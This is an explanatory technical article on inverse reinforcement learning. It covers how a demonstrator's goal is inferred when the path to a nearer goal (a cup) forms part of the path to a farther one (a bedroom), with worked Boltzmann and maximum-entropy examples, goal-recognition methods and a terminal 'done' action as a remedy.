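# Reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning when the path to one goal lies inside the path to another

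## How a goal is inferred from behaviour, and why the answer is rarely unique

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation the agent can get into, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, a learner watches a demonstrator, who may be a person, an animal or a machine, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Economists have studied nearly the same problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is a model of route preferences for Google Maps, which has 360 million parameters and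 was fitted to 110 million trips.

A demonstrator's behaviour is usually consistent with more than one goal. Someone who walks to a cup may want to be at the cup or to carry it to the bedroom, and the path to the cup is the same either way. This ambiguity is a special case, and it is easy to confuse with several more general ambiguities present in every IRL problem.

### A walk through a flat

In a simple example, a flat has seven places in a row: the front door, the hall, the sofa, the rug, the table with a cup on it, the corridor and the bedroom. A woman starts at the sofa and moves one place at a time, left or right. Each place is a *state* and each step is an *action*. Picking up the cup in passing takes no time, and she must pass the table to get from the sofa to the bedroom, so her place is all a learner needs to know about her situation.

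A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as sofa, right, rug, right, table. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states the demonstrator never enters.

Suppose she wants to be at the cup. The step that brings her to the table earns a reward of 10, every other step earns 0, and the episode ends when she arrives. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such a state terminal. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies the reward by a discount factor γ, here 0.9. The cup is therefore worth 10 to her from the rug, 9 from the sofa and 8.1 from the hall. These are the *values* of the three states if she acts as well as she can.

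Most of what follows uses a slightly different quantity, Q*(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. At the sofa, Q* is 9 for a step right. A step left puts her in the hall, where the cup is worth 8.1, so Q* for that step is 7.29 after one more discount.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines a *Markov decision process* by its states, actions, transition function, reward function and discount factor. In general, the transition function gives only the probabilities of the next state, but in the flat every step succeeds.

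### The inverse problem

Russell first posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to Arora and Doshi, he hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are hard to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because a small change in the surroundings can make a copied policy useless while the reward still applies. For example, "get to the cup" is still good advice after somebody moves the table, but "two steps right" is not.

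Ng and Russell (2000) turned this into a definite mathematical question in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner knows the Markov decision process except for its reward function, observes optimal behaviour in it, and has to extract the reward. They also characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a reward that depends only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

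$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 .$$

Here R lists the rewards of the states, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a holds those under action a. The product of the inverse matrix and R gives the value of each state under the policy. So the inequality means that she cannot gain in any state by taking action a once and then returning to her policy.

The condition is a set of linear inequalities in R, which normally has a whole region of solutions. Setting all rewards to zero always satisfies it. Russell saw this difficulty from the start, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit him with observing that the problem is ill-posed even for a learner with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

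### Two models of the demonstrator

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) adds that an IRL problem is complete only with a model of behaviour, which is an assumption about how the demonstrator's policy depends on the reward.

Ng and Russell's formulation assumes an *optimal demonstrator*, who always takes an action with the highest Q*. This model is simple, but it rules out a goal after a single suboptimal action. If the woman takes one step into the hall before she turns round and fetches the cup, the learner has to rule out the cup as her goal, because an optimal demonstrator with that goal would have taken that step with probability zero.

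A *Boltzmann-rational demonstrator* usually takes the better action and sometimes a worse one. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, use the standard form:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\}} .$$

The number λ sets the amount of noise. As it approaches 0, the demonstrator becomes optimal, and as it grows without limit, her choices become random. With λ = 1, the woman at the sofa, whose two actions are worth 9 and 7.29, steps right with probability 0.847. For a given λ, this probability depends only on the difference between the two values, here 1.71, so mistakes that lose more value are rarer.

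The noise in her choices may reflect temporary preferences that the observer cannot see, rather than mistakes. Rawat and Rust derive a formula of the same form for an agent who has such preferences and always chooses optimally. Their Q differs slightly from Q* because it also accounts for the temporary preferences the agent will have in the future.

### From likelihood to posterior

A model of the demonstrator gives the probability of each step under a supposed goal. In a case like the flat, the probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Suppose the learner is comparing two candidate goals, the cup and the front door. The door is two steps to the left of the sofa, and reaching it would also bring a reward of 10. The woman takes two steps to the right.

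| Step | Probability if she wants the cup | Probability if she wants the door |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa to rug | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Rug to table | 0.870 | 0.177 |
| Both steps | 0.737 | 0.027 |

The two steps are about 27 times as probable under the cup as under the door. This number is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule combines it with what the learner believed beforehand:

$$P(R \mid \tau) = \frac{P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(\tau \mid R')\,P(R')} .$$

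P(R) is the prior probability of a reward function, τ is the observed trajectory, and the left-hand side is the posterior. If the learner gave both goals a prior of one half, the cup has a posterior of 0.965. If the learner's prior instead reflected that the woman leaves the flat nine times out of ten when she gets up from the sofa, the same two steps raise the cup's probability only to about 0.75.

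The sum in the denominator of this calculation includes only the goals the learner has thought of. The bedroom is not among them, and no observation can raise the probability of a goal that is missing from the list. The product covers only the two steps, so the calculation does not use the fact that the recording ends at the table.

Ziebart and colleagues proposed another noisy model in 2008, the *maximum-entropy* model, which attaches a probability to a trajectory as a whole. In the notation of Snoswell and colleagues it is

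$$P(\tau \mid R) = \frac{q(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} q(\tau')\,e^{R(\tau')} .$$

R(τ) is the total discounted reward along the trajectory. q(τ) accounts for chance in the starting state and the transitions, and equals 1 in the flat. Z makes the probabilities of all possible trajectories up to some maximum length add up to 1. The name comes from how Ziebart and colleagues derived the formula. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the principle as choosing the most random distribution among all those that match the demonstrator's average on certain measured features, such as distance walked.

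The two noisy models are similar but assign different probabilities. If the woman wants the cup, the direct walk has a discounted total of 9, and a walk that first goes to the hall and back has 7.29. The maximum-entropy model makes the detour 0.18 times as probable as the direct walk, while the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with λ = 1 is 0.13 times as likely to take the detour as the direct walk.

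### Four changes to the reward that behaviour may not reveal

Some ambiguities exist regardless of what the demonstrator wants. Each row of the table shows a replacement for the original reward, which is 10 for reaching the cup.

| Change | Example in the flat | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reward | Every step earns 0, at the table too | Everything becomes optimal |
| Rescaling by a positive number | The cup earns 20 | Stays the same |
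| Adding a constant | Every step earns 2 more | Stays the same only if her actions cannot alter the length of the episode |
| Potential shaping | Stepping from the sofa onto the rug earns 4.5, stepping off the rug costs 5 | Stays the same |

The constant reward is the crudest of the four. If a woman wants nothing, every walk is equally good for her, so her walk to the table never refutes the hypothesis that she wants nothing. Amin and Singh point out that this remains true after any number of experiments. But it depends on assuming that she acts optimally. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator who wanted nothing would choose between her two options with equal probability at each step, so she would take two steps right with probability 0.25, against 0.737 if she wanted the cup. Ten such walks would be almost 50,000 times as likely if she wanted the cup as if she wanted nothing.

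Rescaling the reward only changes its units, so an optimal demonstrator acts the same either way. A noisy demonstrator does not. If the cup earns 20 and λ stays at 1, the probability of a first step to the right rises from 0.847 to 0.968. Doubling λ as well brings it back to 0.847. A learner who does not know how noisy the demonstrator is therefore cannot tell whether the demonstrator wants the cup strongly but acts carelessly, or wants it less and acts more carefully.

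Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant c to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a process that goes on forever, because every policy collects the same extra amount, c/(1 − γ). *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) adds the condition that something other than the agent's choices must fix the length of the episode, which is not the case in the flat. If we add 2 to the reward at every step, walking straight to the cup yields 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, and the episode then ends. Pacing between the sofa and the hall forever yields 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so she would never fetch the cup. The constant would again have no effect on the best policy if she kept receiving it after the episode ended.

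Potential shaping is the least obvious change. Let h be any function that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state. Rawat and Rust write the altered reward as

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s) ,$$

where p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of getting from s to s′ by action a. Each move pays out the discounted potential of the next state and charges the potential of the present one. Over a whole trajectory these payments cancel, except for the charge at the start, which no action can change, and the discounted potential of the final state. If the final state has potential zero, every trajectory from the same start shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays as it was.

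If the rug in the flat has a potential of 5 and every other place has 0, the woman at the sofa gets 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for stepping onto the rug, and then 10 − 5 = 5 for reaching the table, which the discount reduces to 4.5. The total is 9, as before, and the detour through the hall still comes to 7.29. A learner who inferred this reward would conclude that she likes stepping onto the rug. Noise in her choices does not help the learner tell this reward from the original. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains, shaping moves the scores of all actions in a state by the same amount, and the choice probabilities depend only on differences between scores.

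The equivalence holds for the flat as it stands, but Rawat and Rust warn that two such rewards can lead to different behaviour once the transitions change. If a barrier stood between the sofa and the rug, a step right would leave the woman where she is. Under the original reward, she would have nothing left to gain, and either step would be as good as the other. But if the learner has stored the shaped reward as "4.5 for a step right at the sofa", she would receive 4.5 for every push against the barrier, 45 in all.

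So rescaling, shaping and, under its condition, an added constant do not change which behaviour is optimal in the environment where the learner observed it. A robot that adopted the wrong one of two such rewards would still do what the woman wants there. A robot that adopted the constant reward might not, because that reward favours no behaviour over another. A robot that confused the cup with the bedroom might not either, since one goal requires ending the walk at the table and the other requires going on.

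### A whole policy and a few trajectories

The degree of ambiguity also depends on what the learner observes. Amin and Singh distinguish between observing the demonstrator's full policy and observing trajectories, and they consider the first too strong an assumption in many settings. A trajectory shows the policy only in the states it passes through. A reward is therefore consistent with the trajectory if at least one of its optimal policies takes the observed actions in those states, whatever that policy does elsewhere.

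Suppose that reaching the front door also ends the episode and brings an unknown reward d, while the cup still brings 10. An optimal demonstrator at the sofa goes right for every d below 10, so her walk to the table is consistent with all those values. Her full policy would also show what she does in the hall, where the door is one step away and the cup three. If she goes right even from there, d must be below 8.1. Her choice there is informative because the two options are closer in value, but an optimal demonstrator who starts at the sofa never enters the hall.

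Even the exact probabilities of a full policy do not determine a unique reward. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the logarithm of the ratio between two action probabilities equals the difference between their Q* values, divided by λ. If λ is known, the learner can recover the difference of 1.71 at the sofa from the probabilities 0.847 and 0.153, but Q* values of 109 and 107.29 would produce the same probabilities. Rawat and Rust make a similar point by counting. If each action in each place can have its own reward, two actions in each of seven places give fourteen unknown rewards, but the policy contains only seven independent probabilities.

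A handful of trajectories is not even enough to estimate those probabilities. Five demonstrations that all begin with a step right suggest an optimal demonstrator, but the noisy one would also begin all five that way 44% of the time. More recordings from the sofa would give good estimates for the sofa and the rug, and eventually for the hall, where noise sometimes takes her. They would add nothing about the corridor, because every walk that reaches the cup ends at the table.

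## When the path to one goal is part of the path to another

In the flat, the bedroom lies two places beyond the table. A woman who wants to take the cup to the bedroom starts with the same two steps as a woman who wants to be at the cup, so a recording that stops at the table fits both goals. A robot would need to know what should happen next, and that differs between the two goals.

### Three ways for one path to contain another

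The *nearer goal* is the one the demonstrator completes first, and the *farther goal* is the one whose path continues beyond it. *Containment* occurs when a trajectory τ that completes the nearer goal is part of an optimal trajectory τ′ for the farther one. "Part" can mean three different things here.

| Case | How τ′ is built | What a recording of τ′ must miss to look like τ |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | τ, then more steps | The end |
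| Unbroken middle part | Some steps, then τ, then more steps | The beginning and the end |
| Subsequence with gaps | The steps of τ in order, with other steps in between | Steps in the middle, and perhaps both ends |

The walk to the cup is a prefix of the walk to the bedroom. If each step carries the same penalty under both goals, τ is also a best path to the cup, because any shortcut to the cup would also shorten the way to the bedroom. So the learner can't rule out the cup as the goal by treating the walk as an inefficient way to reach it.

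A learner that sees only the middle of a trajectory can usually treat it as a prefix. The rest of an optimal trajectory is optimal from any state along it, so the learner can take the first recorded state as the starting point. This only works if the state includes everything that matters. If the woman picked up a tray before the recording began, and the state lists only her location, the learner is missing a clue about where she is going.

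Observations can also have gaps. Suppose someone picks up a cup, washes it and puts it on a shelf, but the camera misses the washing. The two remaining actions are a complete plan for getting a cup onto the shelf, clean or dirty. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) allow for such gaps by counting observations as fitting a plan if an order-preserving function f maps each observation j to a matching action f(j) in the plan. Any number of actions may be missing, so many more farther goals fit the observations than in the prefix case. A learner that knows the camera misses nothing can rule out the washing. Papers often use "subsequence" for an unbroken part of a plan too, so it helps to check whether a paper allows gaps.

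### A tie on a line

The prefix case is easiest to see if we simplify the flat to a line of numbered cells that continues in both directions. The woman starts at cell 0. The nearer goal, the cup, is at cell 3, and the farther goal, the bedroom, is at cell 6. She can step left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching her goal adds 10 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting. She is Boltzmann-rational with λ = 1, and the learner knows all of this except her goal. The recording shows her taking three steps to the right, from cell 0 to cell 3.

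If she wants the bedroom, cell 3 is an ordinary cell that she walks through. The value of each cell is 10 minus its distance from her goal, which gives these values of Q*:

| Cell | Right, if she wants the cup | Left, if she wants the cup | Right, if she wants the bedroom | Left, if she wants the bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The values are lower when she wants the bedroom, because she has farther to go. But her choice probabilities depend only on the difference between right and left, and this is 2 in every row under both goals. Each step to the right therefore has probability

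$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+1} = 0.881$$

whichever goal she has. The three steps together have probability 0.683 under both goals, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior equals the prior. A learner who thought the two goals equally likely still thinks so, and a learner who put 80% on the bedroom stays at 80%.

The tie doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If the reward for reaching the bedroom were 1,000 instead of 10, all Q* values for that goal would rise by 990 and the differences between them would remain 2. A different step penalty or λ would change the 0.881 equally under both goals. An optimal demonstrator takes the three steps with probability 1 under either goal. The maximum-entropy model also produces a tie, at 0.590, if the learner sets no limit on the length of walks and adds up the probabilities of all walks that begin with these three steps.

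Like the earlier calculation for the flat, this one ignores that the recording stops. That is reasonable if the stop has nothing to do with the woman, as when the camera's battery runs out. Snoswell and colleagues allow for such stops in tasks with no natural end, where some outside process may cut an episode off at any point and start a new one. If the woman had a terminal action, such as saying "done", her using it at cell 3 could break the tie.

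### Why more recordings do not help

With most kinds of uncertainty about a goal, more data helps. In the flat, each walk to the cup multiplied the odds that a noisy demonstrator wanted the cup, rather than nothing, by about three. On the line, each walk multiplies the odds by 1. After n recordings of the same three steps,

$$\frac{P(\text{cup} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{bedroom} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{cup})}{P(\text{bedroom})} \times 1^n .$$

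Her mistakes don't distinguish the two goals either. Suppose she first steps back to −1 and then takes four steps to the right. The step back has probability 0.119 and each of the others 0.881 under both goals. Every other walk that stays to the left of cell 3 until it arrives there is also equally probable under both. From a million recordings of walks from 0 to 3, a learner could estimate the noise in her choices to several decimal places and still learn nothing about whether she wants the cup or the bedroom. This is called *partial identifiability*, which means that even unlimited data of this kind narrows the reward only to a set of candidates.

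The two goals lead to different behaviour only from cell 3 onwards. At cell 4, a woman who wants the bedroom steps right with probability 0.881, and a woman who wants the cup would step left with the same probability, so an observer who knew the full policy could tell the goals apart. But no recording that runs from cell 0 to cell 3 includes cell 4.

The woman's movements can confirm that she wants the bedroom, but not that she wants the cup. If she walks past cell 3 while the camera is still running, she reveals that she wants the bedroom, because the episode would have ended there if she had wanted the cup. If she wants the cup, no step she can take counts against the bedroom.

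### When the tie breaks by itself

The tie on the line is exact partly because there is no discounting. In the original flat, with a discount factor of 0.9, the two steps from the sofa to the table have probability 0.737 if the woman wants the cup and 0.658 if she wants the bedroom, a ratio of 1.12 in favour of the cup. Ten such recordings would bring the ratio to about 3. Discounting shrinks the differences between actions when the reward is far away, so a woman on her way to the bedroom would make slightly more mistakes early on.

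This evidence is fragile because it comes entirely from how often she is expected to make mistakes. It disappears if the learner is unsure of λ. A slightly more careful woman who wants the bedroom (λ = 0.81) takes the two steps with exactly the same probabilities as a woman who wants the cup (λ = 1).

Adding a second dimension breaks the tie more robustly. Suppose the woman starts at (0,0) on an open grid, with the nearer goal at (2,0) and the farther goal at (4,2), and the recording shows her taking two steps to the right. This is the only shortest path to (2,0). There are 15 shortest paths to (4,2), each with four steps right and two steps up, and only 6 of them pass through (2,0). If she chooses among the shortest paths to her goal with equal probability, the two steps have probability 1 under the nearer goal and 6/15 = 0.4 under the farther one. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, which moves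 a learner from even odds to a probability of 0.71 for the nearer goal.

Repetition does help here. Five independent recordings of the same two steps give a ratio of about 98, because a woman heading for (4,2) would be unlikely to take those same two steps every time. Under this model, the ratio for a single recording is always 1 divided by the share of the farther goal's shortest paths that pass through the nearer goal. On the line that share is 1, so repetition doesn't help there.

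The size of the effect depends on how she chooses her path. If she tosses a coin whenever two directions are equally good, instead of picking a whole path at random, she takes two steps right with probability 1/4 under the farther goal, and the ratio is 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational, with four directions to choose from and λ = 1, the ratio is 2.6.

A learner also has to count the alternatives correctly. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) applies Bayes' rule to the maximum-entropy model. The posterior probability of a goal g is then proportional to

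$$P(g)\,\frac{e^{R_g(\tau)}}{Z_g} ,$$

where R_g(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory under that goal. The paper stresses the normalising term Z_g, which reflects how much reward all possible trajectories collect under the same goal. A demonstration is good evidence for a goal if it does better than this background. With the same costs and payoffs as on the line, and counting only shortest paths, the path to (2,0) has a total reward of 8 and each path to (4,2) a total of 4. The normalising terms are e⁸ and 15e⁴, and dividing by them gives 1 against 0.4. A learner who left them out would compare e⁸ with 6e⁴ and find a ratio of 9.1 for the nearer goal. Raising the farther goal's payoff from 10 to 16 would then turn this into a ratio of 44 for the farther goal, although the woman's behaviour would be the same in both cases.

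Paths of equal length can differ in how much they reveal about the goal. Ho and colleagues show this on a small grid with two goals, X and Y, and two shortest paths to each. An observer learns more from whichever path to X someone heading for Y would be less likely to take. In the larger grid, a woman who wants (4,2) can step up first, a move that is not on any shortest path to (2,0). She has no such choice on the line, where there is only one shortest path to each goal.

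Knowing someone's habits can also help tell the goals apart. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Walking east is an equally good start for both. But this person likes to go to the grocery through a park in the north, so starting east suggests they are going to the workplace. The method learns a separate policy for each goal from earlier demonstrations. In a test with habits of this kind, *GRAIL* reports perfect recognition, while a baseline that assumed optimal behaviour gave the shared first segment equal value under both goals.

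In the grocery example, the paths share a beginning, but neither destination lies on the way to the other. The largest set of test goals does include one at (5,1) that lies on a shortest path to another at (7,1). In a separate test using inefficient walks with 30% of each visible, the best score fell from a perfect 1.0 with four goals to 0.84 with six. Adding goals causes all kinds of confusion, so this drop doesn't measure the effect of one path containing another. Habits also require alternative routes, but the line has only one route.

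### From "go to the cup" to "move the cup to the bed"

An earlier IRL experiment contains almost exactly the case of the cup and the bedroom. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to turn a written command into a reward function, so that an agent could plan its own actions in an unfamiliar house. One of their figures shows the path for "go to the cup" in green, and the path for "move the cup to the bed" as the same green segment followed by a blue one.

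The experiments used simulated houses with 1,413 tasks, 697 of the form "go to X" and 716 of the form "move X to Y". The agent could step forward, turn left, turn right, or interact, which picked up a nearby object or dropped the one it held. It had no stop action. For each task, the researchers computed an optimal policy from the true reward, which was 10 for completing the task, and sampled ten demonstrations from that policy. They then used maximum-entropy IRL to fit the network, which took as input the command and simplified images of the surroundings in four directions.

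Someone who sees only the green segment of the line can't tell which task it belongs to. This learner had the command with every demonstration, but it still had to work out what the words meant for the reward.

To test the learned rewards, Fu and colleagues computed the best policy for each and counted how often it completed the task. They also trained a second network directly on the true rewards, as an upper bound. The table gives the success rates in percent.

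| Test | "Move X to Y", from demonstrations | "Go to X", from demonstrations | "Move X to Y", from true rewards | "Go to X", from true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 63.8 | 69.7 | 87.0 | 85.0 |
| New tasks in the same houses | 56.7 | 47.8 | 82.5 | 67.0 |
| New houses | 32.1 | 39.4 | 70.6 | 62.3 |

Apart from misidentified objects and places, a common error was a reward for reaching the destination without putting the object down. Fu and colleagues say this error is reflected in much lower success on the moving tasks. Their results only partly support this, since success was higher on the moving tasks than on the others for new tasks in familiar houses. The comparison with the true rewards is stronger evidence. Learning from demonstrations lowered success by 23, 26 and 39 percentage points on the moving tasks, and by 15, 19 and 23 on the others.

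The error has at least two possible explanations, and the experiment doesn't separate them. One is that the path to one goal contains the path to the other, since arriving at the bed with the cup is the first part of arriving and putting it down. The paper does not trace the error to this overlap. The other is that the reward network may have had trouble distinguishing the states before and after the drop, because it had no separate input for whether the agent was holding the object. The researchers did give that input to a policy they trained for comparison.

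### The same problem in goal recognition

In goal recognition, a neighbouring field, an observer sees some of an agent's actions and infers which goals on a fixed list would explain them. Much of this work builds on automated planning, the search for an efficient sequence of actions that achieves a goal. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, credit Ramírez and Geffner with connecting the two fields in 2009. The basic idea is to plan for each candidate goal from the agent's point of view and check how well the observed actions fit a good plan.

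*Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) defines which goals an ideal recogniser should return. When the observed agent acts optimally, these are the goals for which at least one optimal plan includes the observations. On the line, this definition gives the same tie as before, because requiring the plan to include the observations leaves the minimum plan cost at 3 for the cup and 6 for the bedroom. The recogniser should therefore return both goals, and confidently returning only one is a mistake, even if it happens to be the right one.

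Keren and colleagues asked how long such uncertainty can last. They call a path *non-distinctive* if it is a prefix of optimal paths to at least two different goals. The *worst-case distinctiveness* of an environment is the length of its longest non-distinctive path. In their example, passengers enter an airport hall at one point and walk to either the domestic or the international gate. A passenger can take four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4.

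On the line the value is 3, the full length of the path to the cup. Keren and colleagues prove that the non-distinctive path for two goals can never be longer than the optimal path to the nearer goal. Containment is the case that reaches this limit. It is also an exception to their remark that every optimal agent ends with a distinctive path to its goal, because the woman who wants the cup never takes a distinctive step.

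Worst-case distinctiveness reflects only the worst case, so it does not show how many of the shortest paths to the farther goal pass through the nearer one. On the grid with goals at (2,0) and (4,2), its value is 2, which is again the full length of the path to the nearer goal. Only 6 of the 15 shortest paths to the farther goal pass through the nearer one, but the measure does not distinguish this grid from one where all 15 do.

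Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Keren et al. extended the measure to agents who take detours, by mistake or on purpose, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* covers recordings with gaps by counting the steps an agent can take before the observed part of the path reveals the goal. If the camera on the line misses the steps from 3 to 4 and from 4 to 5, the measure rises from 3 steps to 5.

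The method of Pereira and colleagues avoids most of the planning but is biased towards the nearer goal. It uses *landmarks*, facts that must be true at some point in every plan for a goal. To reach cell 3, the woman has to be at cells 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that goal has four landmarks. Cell 6 has seven. The method scores a goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has achieved, or by an average of such shares if the goal has several parts. After three steps to the right, the cup scores 4/4 = 1 and the bedroom 4/7 = 0.57. The method picks the cup, although the steps are equally probable under both goals. If the woman walks all the way to cell 6, both score 1, so the bedroom never scores higher than the cup.

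Pereira and colleagues also propose a second score, which gives less weight to landmarks that several goals share. On the line, it does worse than the first. The cup's four landmarks are all shared, so each counts half. After three steps the cup still scores 2/2 = 1, while the bedroom drops to 2/5 = 0.4.

They prove that the correct goal always gets the highest score, possibly tied with others, if the observations are complete and no goal in the list is a subgoal of another. They explain the second condition with positions d and g on a row of landmarks from a to g, where the counts are the same as on the line. In their view, any measure based on distance to the goal will favour the subgoal until the agent has moved past it and is closer to the other goal.

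Formally, the theorem excludes pairs of goals in which the facts that make up one are a subset of the facts that make up the other. "At cell 3" is not a subset of "at cell 6", because nobody is in both cells at once. Checking the candidate list for subsets would therefore not exclude the cup and the bedroom, even though one lies on the only path to the other.

### Wanted for itself, or only on the way

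So far the recording has stopped at the nearer goal. If it covers the whole path to the farther one, it is similarly unclear whether the demonstrator also wanted what she achieved on the way. VentureBeat gives the example of someone who moves a tablecloth, perhaps to get it out of sight, to reach a knife underneath, or both.

The preprint *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) gives a different example. A person moves a box of crackers into a storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. The box may belong in storage, or it may just have been in the way of the bowl.

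The line has the same ambiguity. Suppose the recording shows the woman walking from 0 to 6, and the learner has to infer whether she also wanted to pass cell 3 for the cup. If her first visit to cell 3 earned a bonus, the values of all cells before it would rise by the same amount, and each step to the right would still have probability 0.881. So the complete walk to the bedroom is equally likely whether or not she cared about the cup.

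*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes the general problem of how an observer can tell which of two goals an agent is directed at when one consists of the propositions p₁ to pₙ and the other consists of the same propositions and one more. The paper's example is a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it now and eat it later. One could ask whether the mouse would still go for cheese that it could only eat later, but that question is about a different situation from the one observed.

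Huang and colleagues look for the answer in the details of the movement. For each candidate purpose g, they compare the path the object took from its start s to its end point q with the cheapest path that would have served g:

$$P(\xi_{s \to q} \mid g) \propto \frac{\exp\{-C(\xi_{s \to q}) - C(\xi^*_{q \to g})\}}{\exp\{-C(\xi^*_{s \to g})\}} .$$

Here ξ is the observed path, C is the cost, and ξ* is a path with the lowest cost. Suppose that moving the box 1 unit would have cleared the way for the bowl, but the person carried it 4 units into storage. This path scores 1 for putting the box in storage, because it is perfectly efficient, but only e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 for clearing the way, because it is 3 units longer than necessary. It therefore supports storage about 20 times as strongly. If the nearest free spot is in the storage area, both goals score 1 and the method has to rely on the prior. The three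 steps on the line also score 1 for both the cup and the bedroom.

The method therefore needs the demonstration to include some wasted effort. Huang and colleagues justify this requirement by assuming that the demonstrator is trying to make the goal clear. They tested the method on 96 videos of 24 tasks in a mock kitchen. In each task, somebody cooked soup or spam after moving an object that blocked one of the steps, and in half the tasks the object's new place was part of the goal. The method identified the complete goal correctly in 47% of cases, compared with 26% for the best existing method they tried and 29% for their own method without the "out of the way" explanation. Inferring the goal from the final scene never gave a completely correct answer. It found 98% of the facts that belonged to the goal but also included many that merely happened to be true at the end.

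After deciding which results were intentional, Huang and colleagues deal with containment directly by removing any that were preconditions for a later intentional result. Putting the bowl on the stove, for example, counts as a means of cooking its contents. This rule favours the farther goal, unlike the landmark score, which favours the nearer one. If passing the cup counts as a precondition for reaching the bedroom, the rule would remove the cup from the woman's goals even if she had wanted both.

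## The first answer: let the demonstrator say when the task is done

On the line, the cup and bedroom goals lead to different behaviour only from cell 3 onwards, and the recording stops at cell 3. The simplest remedy is to also record whether the woman has finished at that point. She knows this and can easily indicate it by saying "done" or pressing a button. In an IRL model, this gives her a *terminal action*, which ends the episode and which the learner treats as a choice like a step to the left or right.

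This remedy adds information at the one cell where the learner lacks it. The learner doesn't have to assume that some goals are more common than others, and the woman doesn't have to answer questions or repeat her walk. Nobody has to work out in advance which goals the learner might confuse, because an ending at cell 3 counts against every goal further along the line, including those at cells 4 and 5. One demonstration that includes the ending can break the tie, which no number of recordings without it could do.

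### Ending at cell 3

Suppose the woman can now step left, step right or end the episode. Ending gives a reward of 10 at her goal and 0 anywhere else, with no penalty for the action itself. Arriving at her goal no longer ends the episode or gives a reward by itself. Each step still carries a penalty of 1, and λ is still 1.

If she wants the cup, ending at cell 3 is worth 10. A step in either direction is worth 8, because leaving and coming back each subtract 1. If she wants the bedroom, ending at cell 3 is worth 0. A step right is worth 7, because the bedroom is three steps away, and a step left is worth 5, because it adds two steps to the trip.

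| Action at cell 3 | Q*, if she wants the cup | Probability | Q*, if she wants the bedroom | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 10 | 0.787 | 0 | 0.0008 |
| Right | 8 | 0.107 | 7 | 0.880 |
| Left | 8 | 0.107 | 5 | 0.119 |

The two probabilities of ending come from the Boltzmann formula:

$$P(\text{end}\mid\text{cup})=\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10}+2e^{8}}=0.787,\qquad P(\text{end}\mid\text{bedroom})=\frac{1}{e^{7}+e^{5}+1}=0.0008 .$$

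Their ratio is about 980. The three steps before the ending are now slightly more probable if she wants the cup, too. She could have ended at cell 0, 1 or 2, and she is slightly more likely to give up there when the goal is six steps from the start than when it is three. The three steps therefore have probability 0.683 if she wants the cup and 0.667 if she wants the bedroom. The whole record, three steps and an ending, is about 1,000 times as probable if she wants the cup as if she wants the bedroom. A learner who began with even odds now puts 99.9% on the cup, and one who began with 80% on the bedroom puts 99.6% on the cup.

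The ratio depends on how much she would lose by ending too early and on how noisy her choices are. If the bedroom were at cell 9, she would have only 4 left to gain at cell 3, and the ratio for the whole record would fall to about 77. With the bedroom back at cell 6 but twice as much noise (λ = 2), the ratio is about 31. An optimal demonstrator who wanted the bedroom would never end at cell 3, so if the demonstrator is optimal, a single ending there rules the bedroom out.

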